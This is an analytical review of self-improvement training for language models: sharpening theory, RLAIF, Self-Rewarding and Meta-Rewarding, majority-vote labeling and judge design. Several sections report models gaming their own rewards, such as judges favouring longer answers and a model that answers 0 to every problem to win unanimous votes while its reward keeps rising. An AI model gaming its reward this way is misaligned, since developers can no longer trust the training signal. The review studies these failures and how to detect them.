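Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, the log probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. Training a model toward answers it already gives high probability can still change its output, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely full answer can start with an unlikely token. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely endings. It starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and continues in the same way in 90% of those cases. Each "A" answer then has a probability of 6%, while the main "B" answer has 36%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, starts with "A" and so never produces the "B" answer.

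Call the most likely answer $y^*(x)$. A model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

In words, it gives the starting model's top-ranked answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. If there is a single top-ranked answer, $\delta$ below one half is enough for greedy decoding to find it.

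The main guarantee concerns a simple procedure, which samples $N$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, keeps the likeliest answer to each, and fine-tunes on those. How many samples this takes depends on how rare the favorite answers are, which the coverage coefficient measures:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the favorite has a probability of 1/20 on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 20, and 60 samples will include it about 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues set $N=N^*\log(2/\delta)$ and prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

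$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\,n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The left side is the share of prompts on which sharpening fails. More prompts shrink one term on the right, and more answers per prompt shrink the other. The proof assumes that some model in $\Pi$ can reproduce the distribution of the selected answers. Reaching a failure rate of $\epsilon$ takes a total number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, apart from the other factors. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, no method that samples the same number of answers to every prompt and reads off their probabilities can do substantially better. A variant that decides prompt by prompt how many answers to sample gets around this limit, and its cost grows only as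 $1/\epsilon$.

The coverage condition is hard to meet. Because $C_{\text{cov}}$ averages inverse probabilities, a few prompts on which the favorite answer is improbable can dominate it. If the favorite has a probability of one in a million on 1% of prompts, those prompts alone add 10,000 to the average. Long answers make the condition even harder to meet because, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the probability of a whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length. If no token in a 200-token favorite has a probability above 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of at most about one in 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues soften the condition by also counting nearly-best answers, and show that a reinforcement learning method with deliberate exploration can avoid it for some classes of model.

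The theorem does not address whether $y^*(x)$ is correct. That is an empirical question, and the evidence is fairly encouraging. Huang and colleagues tested models mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice science, and for every pair of model and task, correct answers tended to be more probable than incorrect ones. Picking the most likely of up to 50 answers always beat sampling one at random, but did not always beat greedy decoding. In some cases, drawing more samples made the results worse, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most likely answers were too short to contain any reasoning.

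### What happens when the process repeats

If the self-reward is the model's own log probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, a fully optimized round of training squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. After four rounds, three answers that started at 40%, 35% and 25% have probabilities of 89%, 11% and less than 0.1%. Accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to 89% if the first answer is right, but falls from 35% to 11% if the second is.

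The order of the answers never changes, so across many prompts, accuracy moves toward the share of prompts on which the model's top-ranked answer is right. If that share is 55%, a model that starts at 40% accuracy can gain at most 15 percentage points this way. When a judge supplies the reward, the limit is the share of prompts on which the answer the judge scores highest, among those the policy can realistically produce, is a good one.

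Fu and colleagues make a more optimistic argument about repeated rounds. They study the same log-probability reward, but recompute it from the current model each time. For a single round, they prove that any method will fail on a sizable share of prompts in the worst case if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of answers each, they bound the share of prompts on which the model fails to settle on its own favorite answer by roughly

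$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability margin between a favorite and its runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favorite on any prompt. $B_T$ captures the effect of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

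The formula supports much less than that. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, which does not shrink with more rounds. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and $\kappa_0$ at its maximum of 100, the sum $A+B_T$ is 20 after one round, 13 after two, and never below 10. Rounds after the first can therefore at most halve the bound, though the true failure rate might fall faster, since this is only an upper limit. This bound, too, leaves out correctness, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success.

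In Song and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds, the gap on grade-school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models were from 2024, so current ones may take a different number of rounds.

### Whether sharpening counts as improvement

One can object that a sharpened model has learned nothing, because it could already give the good answer and now just gives it more often. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only shifts probability among answers the model could already give, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large $k$ stays the same or falls.

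Song and colleagues saw this pattern in self-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports it even in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose rewards came from checking its answers. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but with 64 attempts, the original model solved more problems than the trained one.

But most people ask a question only once. Suppose training raises the chance of a good answer from 5% to 60%. Without the training, a user would need 18 attempts for a 60% chance of seeing a good answer, and would then have to pick it out from the bad ones. Someone who can't do that gets no benefit from the extra attempts, so the trained model is clearly better for them, however it performs at $k=64$. The lost diversity mainly hurts those who sample many times and can check the results, including a developer who wants to train the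 model further.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested whether sharpening alone could match training with correct rewards. They trained small models on mathematics with the same algorithm and changed only the reward, which was either the starting model's log probability or a check against the known answer. Qwen2.5-3B started at 58% on one test. It reached 67% and stayed there when rewarded for correct answers. With the log-probability reward, it peaked at about 64% and then fell to 20% while its measured reward kept rising.

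The collapse happened because raw probability favors short answers. Each added token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so a 10-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token (35% overall) scores higher than a 100-token answer with 0.95 per token (0.6%). When Mittal and colleagues scored all answers at a fixed length, the same model ended at 60%. A judge with a sensible rubric need not share this fault, so the result is a warning about raw probability more than about self-labeling in general. But it also suggests that training with correct rewards does something that pure sharpening doesn't, so the successes of training with correct rewards are weak evidence for training on a model's own verdicts.

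### Better answers, wider capability and unlimited improvement

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The modest claim is that self-labeling raises the average quality of a model's answers. The filtering calculation supports this claim whenever the judge accepts good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, and Song and colleagues found that this holds for many models on mathematics. The sharpening theory describes how much sampling the gain requires, assuming that the answers a model rates highly are good.

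A stronger claim is that the model becomes able to do things it could not do before. This inability is hard to define because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose asking what a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. Training counts as elicitation if it makes answers already within reach more frequent, and as creation if it brings new answers within reach. The distinction depends on the budget, since an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with 100 attempts but within reach with a million.

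A single round of filtering can't directly establish this stronger claim, since the old model wrote every accepted answer. But practice on easier problems could indirectly help the model solve harder ones. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. If successes on the two steps are independent, it solves the problem once in a million attempts. If it practices each step separately on easier problems until it succeeds half the time, it will solve the hard problem one time in four, even though its training data contained no solution to that problem. Song and colleagues consider such a spillover conceivable but saw no sign of it.

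*KARL* (2026) reports a result closer to new capability in agents, which work through a task in many steps. After three iterations of reinforcement learning, two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model. The gain is large, but it doesn't show how the starting model would have scored with 1,000 attempts.

Filtering and sharpening both need a judge that can still separate good answers from bad ones after each round. Neither therefore gives a reason to expect the strongest claim, that self-improvement can continue without limit, to hold. Yang and colleagues envision repeated rounds that could take a model beyond human-level intelligence, which the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, which tends to converge, from open-ended loops that also change the evaluator,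 leaving no fixed standard for checking whether a change was an improvement.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple way to see what unlimited improvement would require. They assume that the policy improves at a rate $\alpha E$ and the model's self-selected answers at a rate $\beta E$, where $E$ grows with the gap between the two and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The gap then closes exponentially. In the simplest case, where $E$ is proportional to the gap, the policy's total gain is

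$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\times\text{initial gap}$$

If the selected answers never get better, the policy gains exactly the initial gap. If they improve half as fast as the policy, it gains twice that gap, and if they improve 90% as fast, it gains ten times that gap. Yuan and colleagues hope that a model becomes a better judge as it trains, which in these equations means that $\beta$ is close to $\alpha$. Improvement would be unlimited only if $\beta$ matched $\alpha$ indefinitely, so that the gap never closed. The equations are assumptions, which Sun and colleagues fitted to training curves. They also measure improvement by the model's uncertainty about its answers, so growing confidence in a mistake would count as progress.

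## Experiments in which the labeler is no larger than the policy

When a policy improves after training on labels from a model its own size, it may be making better use of its existing capabilities, or it may be learning something from a labeler that was trained differently. The more similar the two models are, the less plausible the second explanation is.

### Same size, different weights

For summarization, Lee and colleagues tried a small labeler, PaLM 2 XS, that was the same size as the policy. Human raters preferred the policy trained with its feedback to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length.

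Lee and colleagues don't call this strict self-improvement, because the labeler and the policy had different weights. Both began as PaLM 2 XS, but the labeler was the general instruction-tuned version, while the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries written by Reddit users. The labeler had therefore learned things about good answers that the policy's training never covered, and some of the gain may have come from passing that knowledge to the policy. A simple control would be to have the labeler write summaries itself. If raters liked those as much as the trained policy's, the training mostly brought the policy up to the labeler's level.

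The run still suggests that a labeler can be useful without being very accurate. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, yet the reward model trained on its labels picked the human-preferred summary 66.4% of the time. With PaLM 2 L as the labeler, the reward model did worse than the labeler. The labelers and reward models were tested on different pairs, and the labelers' pairs were probably easier, so the reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels may have outperformed its labeler by more than 3.7 points. One would expect this improvement if many of the small labeler's errors were random and partly canceled out over 92,000 pairs.

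When PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second position 99% of the time. Averaging over the two orders works best when position bias is consistently in one direction, as it was here.

### The same checkpoint

Lee and colleagues ran a strict test on the helpfulness task, using the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as both the starting policy and the labeler. The labeler's copy stayed fixed while the policy trained. It rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating served directly as the reward. Human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

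That is slightly above the 63% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels and the 64% for the one trained on human labels. But those two policies learned from a reward model, so the comparison mixes the effect of the labeler with the effect of direct scoring. Lee and colleagues give no length-corrected figure for the strict run. The correction lowered the figures for the other helpfulness policies by two or three points, and a similar drop here would still leave a clear gain.

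Because people did the grading, this is the best evidence in this section that a model can improve using only its own judgments. The model did have some outside help, since the prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, and an off-the-shelf model and a few manual checks helped to choose the final checkpoint. Neither the prompts nor the checkpoint selection seems enough to explain a 66% win rate.

Neither run shows how far the process can go. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing fresh answers from the policy, so even one run involves many small improvements, but the labeler stayed fixed, and nobody repeated the process with the improved model as the labeler. Under Yang and colleagues' broader definition, which requires each round to build on the last, the strict run would arguably not count as self-improvement. Both runs also used tasks in which a small model can tell a decent answer from a poor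 one. Neither included mathematics, code or questions about obscure facts, where a model that answers badly is more likely to judge badly too.

### Repeated rounds

Yuan and colleagues replaced the judge with the improved model. They started with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and two small sets of human data. One held 3,200 prompts with good human answers, and the other held 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that ranked the answers in the same order. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, which could both answer prompts and judge answers.

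A separate chat model then wrote new prompts. The first model wrote four answers to each, scored every answer three times against a rubric and averaged the scores. The rubric adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its wording matters a great deal: before any training on judging examples, the fine-tuned model ordered 65.1% of pairs as people had with this rubric, and only 26.6% with a different five-point scale. (The second figure is below chance, presumably because ties counted as errors.)

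DPO on 3,964 pairs of best and worst answers produced the second model. DPO on 6,942 pairs, made in the same way with the second model, produced the third. The model trained on its own judgments only twice, because the first of the three iterations that Yuan and colleagues count is ordinary fine-tuning on human data.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models (2024)*, from a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, addresses a weakness in this design. The training pairs teach the model to answer but not to judge. The team argues that if the model's judging doesn't improve, its progress will soon level off or the policy will start to exploit the judge's errors. They therefore give the same model a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgments and picks the one that better applies the rubric.

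In each round, the model writes seven answers per prompt and judges each answer eleven times. The average scores determine which answers form a training pair. To train the model's judging, the meta-judge compares the judgments of the answer whose scores vary most, two at a time and in both orders. These comparisons produce a ranking, and the top and bottom judgments form a second kind of pair. DPO trains the model on both kinds.

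The team also had to stop answers from growing longer, because the judge favored length. They chose the shortest answer with a near-best score as the winner and the longest with a near-worst score as the loser. If scores run from 2 to 5 and the tolerance is 20% of the range, any answer with at least 4.4 can win and any with at most 2.6 can lose. The meta-judge, which judges the judgments, also favored long ones, so they filtered out pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

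The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday prompts. The figures for the two Llama 3 models are adjusted for answer length, unlike those for Llama 2. "Start" is the model after fine-tuning on human data.

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | – | – |
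| Self-Rewarding with length control, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

With the length control in place, Self-Rewarding gained 4.5 points in its third round and 0.6 in its fourth, which looks like the start of a plateau. Meta-Rewarding gained 4 points in its fourth round. This fits the team's argument only loosely, because the two methods were less than a point apart after three rounds and Meta-Rewarding trained the model's judging only in the first two. Nearly all of its advantage therefore appeared two rounds after that training had ended. Each win rate also has a sampling error of up to about 1.7 points. Running a fifth and sixth round would have been more informative than any further analysis of the fourth.

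Meta-Rewarding's final score was also slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, a similar iterative method that started from the same model but took its rewards from a separate reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, training on an 8-billion-parameter model's own judgments worked about as well as training on that reward model's scores.

### Did the judging improve too?

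Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model that learned to answer better would also judge better. Fine-tuning on human-ranked judging examples raised its agreement with people on held-out pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. Training on its own labels then raised agreement to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two, a gain of 3 points compared with 13.6 from the human rankings. The test set was so small that the gain from each round was no larger than the sampling error of a single figure. The second round also brought no gain on a stricter measure, how often the model put all the answers to a prompt in the human order.

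*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports that the model's judging improved, as measured by agreement with human rankings and with GPT-4's rankings of the model's own answers. The second test is closer to the judge's task in training, but it relies on GPT-4's preferences.

It is harder to say how much the answers improved, because GPT-4 did nearly all the grading. Yuan and colleagues checked its grades by comparing answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they also preferred the later models. But their model's answers had grown to 2.3 times their original length, and neither GPT-4's win rates nor their own comparison corrects for that.

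While the judge-graded scores doubled, scores on tests with exact answers fell slightly or stayed flat. From the first model to the third, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics, from 57.5% to 53.1% on science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. It stayed at 69% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Yuan and colleagues call the results roughly similar and point out that the training prompts had little to do with these skills. That is fair, and the losses are small, but the results show that the model's gains were not in general ability.

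Their explanation suggests training on mathematics and judging it more carefully. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models (2025)* does this by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers, because earlier self-rewarding methods had performed poorly in mathematics.

### A frozen copy of the starting model

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to a fixed judge. It is a copy of the starting policy, so the improvement can't come from a stronger model. The tasks are medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The judge marks each criterion "True" or "False", and the criteria marked as met add up to the answer's reward.

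Their addition is a way to find out which words earned the reward. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ in the answer, and $g_t$ for the gradient of the log probability of the judge's verdict with respect to that embedding. The method computes

$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{e^{\,b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,b_k/\tau}}\; r$$

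where $r$ is the reward for the criterion. The first quantity estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and the second divides the reward among the tokens accordingly, more sharply when $\tau$ is small. If a three-token answer has contributions of 1, 0 and 0 and $\tau$ is 1, the first token gets 58% of the reward and the others get 21% each. In ordinary GRPO, all three would share the same credit.

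The most useful experiment on labeler size trained the same policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with different judges. A much larger model, Qwen3 30B, graded the trained policies on held-out questions.

| Judge during training | ResearchQA | HealthBench | RaR-Science | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.2 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 27.7 |
| Frozen copy of the policy | 55.0 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 35.5 |
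| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 55.4 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 36.3 |

A judge with 20 times as many parameters beat a copy of the policy by at most 1.4 points. The last row is surprising because the judge there seems to be the same model that did the grading, which should favor a policy trained on its judgments. Self-judging also improved scores on all four tests when the grader was Mistral Small, a model from another family.

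The rubrics probably explain much of this. They come with the datasets, one set of criteria per question, and a criterion can name a fact that a good answer should include. The judge then only has to check whether the answer includes the fact, which is much easier than knowing it. So although the experiment restricts the judge's weights, the criteria give the judge a good deal of outside information. The result is encouraging for developers who have such rubrics, but it is weak evidence about a model that has to rely on its own sense of quality.

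The evidence for dividing the reward among tokens is weaker than for self-judging. One comparison in the paper lists scores for ordinary GRPO that are identical to the untrained model's, apparently by mistake. With the correct scores from the main results, two simpler ways of dividing the reward each beat ordinary GRPO on two tests and lose on the other two, while the full method still beats it on all four.

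Results on questions with exact answers also provide almost no support. After training on open-ended science questions, the policy scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, compared with 24.7% with ordinary GRPO. Random guessing would average 25%.

### A judge that changes with the policy

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a judge that shared the policy's weights and changed at every training step. The policy was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters, and its task was to argue moral dilemmas from classic novels.

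For each dilemma, the policy writes eight arguments from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compares all 28 pairs in both orders and picks the better argument each time. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. Each argument gets a strength score based on these comparisons, with a deduction for length, and training raises the probability of arguments that score higher than the rest of their group.

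The starting judge was reasonably good. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it gave a consistent preference in two-thirds of cases, and 78.5% of those preferences matched human ratings. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached 80.4% and was inconsistent much less often.

Training made the policy more decisive but did not improve its moral judgment. On ambiguous moral choices, the share of verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. Accuracy in matching fables to their morals, a task with a fixed answer key, fell from 56.5% to 53.4% (95% interval for the drop: 1.5 to 4.8 points). The policy sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%). It also accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, and the larger Gemma model's grades of the same answers showed the same increase.

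Training also made the model less consistent at comparing arguments, although its moral verdicts had become more consistent. On pairs that it could resolve both before and after training, it agreed with people as often as before. But the share of all pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, so it gave about a fifth fewer usable verdicts.

The experiment can't show whether changes in the judge during training caused these results, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no run with a fixed judge and trained each configuration only once. Rewarding good arguments may be a poor way to teach good judgment, whatever the source of the reward. The original model, given four worked examples in its prompt and no training, was also steadier than the trained one, with only 2.1% of its verdicts changing with the order of the options. No person rated the trained policy's arguments, so the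 experiment doesn't show whether rewarding them made them better.

### Majority votes and confidence

In mathematics, a model can label its own answers without a rubric. The most common method is majority voting, in which the model answers the same problem many times, the most frequent final answer is treated as correct, and every attempt that reached it gets a reward of 1. If 9 of 16 attempts give the answer 12, those 9 are rewarded even if 12 is wrong. Other methods reward the model's confidence, as in the log-probability reward of Fu and colleagues, or low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on a few alternatives.

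It is easy to see where a vote leads on a single problem. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_j$ that of any other. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the sample is large enough for the vote to come out right, the training follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_j} = p_1\,(1-p_1+p_j) > 0$$

up to the learning rate. The leading answer's advantage always grows, and correctness appears nowhere in the formula. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth (2025)* proves the corresponding result for majority voting: the probability of the model's favorite answer converges to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the reward and the truth part ways.

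This alone, like sharpening, would raise accuracy to the share of problems on which the leading answer is right. Accuracy would then plateau, and nothing in the formula would make it fall.

In practice it often falls a long way. *Co-rewarding (2025)* tried three self-rewarding methods on two sets of mathematics problems, and all three collapsed on both. With majority voting, the labels became slightly more accurate at first and then almost entirely wrong, while the reward reached its maximum. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* gives examples of what such a model writes. After 846 training steps, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Every attempt at every problem ended in 0, so the vote was always unanimous.

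An earlier warning sign is the majority ratio, the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. In *From the Inside Out (2026)*, which trained Qwen2.5 7B on competition problems, this ratio rose much faster when the reward came from voting than when it came from known correct answers, and under voting it rose faster than the model's accuracy.

The formula misses the collapse because it treats each problem separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them. A change that makes 0 more likely on one problem makes it slightly more likely on all the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement (2026)* attributes the collapse to such a shared direction in the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that training on each problem pushes the model toward that problem's leading answer with a strength of 1, and toward a common answer on every problem with a strength of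 0.005. With 100 problems, the common pushes on each problem add up to 0.5, which is weaker than the individual push. With 500, they add up to 2.5, so the common answer prevails.

This would explain a finding the paper cites, that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. The finding is odd because more data usually protects a model from learning quirks. In the paper's own experiments, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring the direction caused it again, which is strong evidence for the mechanism. The paper's forecasts ranked the runs by risk, but as yes-or-no predictions they were no more accurate than predicting collapse for every run.

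*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients (2026)* uses the same idea to explain how training can succeed despite wrong votes. If the wrong votes on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel within a batch, and training proceeds much as it would with correct answers. The errors do damage when they push the weights in a common direction. This is the same distinction as between random and systematic labeling errors, except that here the policy can create the systematic error during training.

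The test problems have known answers, so these studies can measure accuracy exactly, without relying on another model's judgment. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* notes that gains in such experiments can come from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from test problems that were in the model's original training data. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes.

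### Whether to freeze the judge or let it learn

A frozen judge gives the policy a fixed target. With a KL penalty toward the starting model, the judge's scores determine the ideal policy before training begins, which limits how far the policy can improve. A judge that learns could raise that limit, but it could also lower its standard, and then the reward would no longer show whether the policy was improving.

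How often the judge changes probably matters as well. In Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, the model scores a whole batch of answers before training starts, so updates to the policy during that round can't change the scores. With majority voting at every step, each update changes the answers that determine later labels, so an error that starts to spread soon gains more votes.

*Co-rewarding* tests a compromise, a reference model that follows the policy slowly. After each step, its weights move a small part of the way toward the policy's:

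$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the original weights still make up 37% of the reference model after 100 steps. The reference model supplies the labels, so a sudden shift in the policy has little immediate effect on them. The paper compares this with a reference that never changes and with ordinary voting, and concludes that the slow updating is essential to better labels. A second method, which labels each question using answers to a rephrased copy, also kept training stable. A policy that answers 0 to everything would still give matching answers to the original and the rephrased question, so rephrasing presumably makes the collapse harder to reach but does not rule it out.

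That comparison concerns problems with short numerical answers. None of these experiments compares a frozen judge with a learning one on summaries, advice or argument, with all else equal. Such a test would start four copies of one model with the same prompts and rubric. One judge would stay frozen, one would change after each round, one would follow the policy slowly and one would change at every step. Running each setup for eight or ten rounds, and repeating it a few times, should be enough to tell a plateau from a bad round. People would rate the open-ended answers, and questions with exact answers would show whether other abilities had declined.

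### Where gains last and where they stop

Self-labeling has produced gains with every kind of judge described here, at least early in training. There is less evidence that the gains last, since the longest series on open-ended tasks ran for four rounds and GPT-4 graded it. Results have been steadier when something besides the current policy constrains the judge: rubrics written for each question, human rankings in the judge's early training, or a reference model that changes slowly. Length control serves a similar purpose, because without it the judges in both repeated-round studies would have rewarded longer answers.

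Gains level off when the answers improve faster than the judging. Self-Rewarding's fourth round on Llama 3 may be an example, and Song and colleagues saw the margin for self-improvement on grade-school mathematics nearly vanish after two or three rounds. The sharp declines occurred when models were rewarded for agreement or confidence over long runs and on large sets of problems. A developer using those methods can track the majority ratio and test the model on a few hundred held-out problems with known answers. Doing so would reveal that the model had begun to answer 0 much earlier than the reward would.

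The judge's size relative to the policy seems to matter less than any of the factors above. With rubrics, a frozen copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as a judge 20 times larger, and in Lee and colleagues' strict run, human raters found that a small model improved after training on its own ratings. In both cases, assessing the answers required little more knowledge than the policy had. None of these experiments shows a model improving over many rounds on questions where its own judgment was initially poor.

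## Using the labeler's score directly as the reward

In the strict self-improvement run, PaLM 2 XS graded the policy's answers, and each grade served as the reward, with no separate reward model. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

### From ten probabilities to one reward

Each time the policy writes an answer, the training program puts it into a prompt for the labeler. The summarization prompt contains the Reddit post, the summary, and an instruction to grade the summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), and it ends with "SCORE:". The helpfulness prompt uses a scale from useless and dishonest to perfectly helpful and honest.

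The labeler gives no rationale and doesn't even have to write the grade. The program reads how probable each of the ten grades is as the next token, rescales the ten probabilities to sum to one, and takes the weighted mean:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

It then rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. If the labeler puts a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, the mean is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. Under linear rescaling, the reward is

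$$r=\frac{s-5.5}{4.5}=\frac{2.2}{4.5}\approx 0.49$$

(Some tokenizers split "10" into two tokens. The probability of "1" then includes cases where the labeler was about to write "10", and the program has to separate the two.)

Now suppose a second answer gets probabilities of 0.5 on 7, 0.2 on 8 and 0.3 on 9. If the labeler gave only its most likely grade, both answers would get a 7 and the same reward. The weighted means are 7.7 and 7.8, so the second answer gets a slightly higher reward. Randomly sampled grades would also favor the second answer on average, but they vary a lot. Telling the two answers apart with reasonable confidence would take about 550 sampled grades of each, whereas reading the probabilities takes one pass per answer.

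Such small differences matter because the KL penalty is weak. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.1 grade points raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 56% in the optimal policy.

The extra precision does not make the labeler more accurate. If the second answer's extra tenth of a point comes from the labeler's bias toward a certain phrase, training will reinforce that phrase. The risk is greater with GRPO, which divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. Eight answers with grades between 7.70 and 7.72 can then change the policy as much as eight with grades between 3 and 9. Lee and colleagues used an older algorithm, REINFORCE with a learned baseline, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

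### Direct scores against a reward model

For summarization, Lee and colleagues compared a policy trained with direct RLAIF to the earlier policy trained through a reward model, with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler for both. Human raters preferred the direct policy to the SFT baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the reward-model policy. When raters compared the two policies' summaries with each other, they preferred the direct policy's 60% of the time. After the correction for length, the three figures fall to 65%, 59% and 56%.

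Direct scoring therefore keeps its six-point lead over the SFT baseline after the correction, but its head-to-head win rate falls from 10 points above 50% to 6 points above. The uncorrected differences are statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation between rated examples. Training each policy again could have given different results.

The small labeler's direct scores also compare well with a reward model trained on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L, which produced a policy with a corrected win rate of 59% over SFT. Lee and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison of the two policies, but a developer who can afford only a small labeler might make up some of the difference by dropping the reward model.

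### Imitation errors and staleness

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. First, a reward model imitates the labeler imperfectly, so removing it removes a source of error. Second, a reward model goes stale because it is usually trained on answers from the starting policy, and the policy's answers become less like those as training continues.

A fixed reward model can go stale, becoming less accurate on the policy's answers as training changes them. Suppose its score is off by 0.1 on familiar kinds of answer and by 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the starting policy's answers are unfamiliar, the average error is about 0.11. If training raises that share to 60%, the average error rises to 0.34.

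In the summarization experiment, the mismatch probably existed from the start, because the answer pairs came from OpenAI's dataset and often from policies other than the one being trained. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this initial mismatch from the one that develops as the policy learns. Only the later mismatch is staleness in the usual sense, but both would give direct scoring an advantage.

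The first explanation also has a weakness. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels seems to have agreed with people more often than PaLM 2 XS did, so it may have improved on the labeler it was trained to imitate.

Three other differences between the runs could explain the result. For the reward model, the labeler wrote a rationale and then compared two summaries, but in direct RLAIF it graded one summary without a rationale. A single summary also has no position, so PaLM 2 XS's severe position bias could not affect its grades. If avoiding that bias produced most of the gain, a larger labeler would gain much less from direct scoring.

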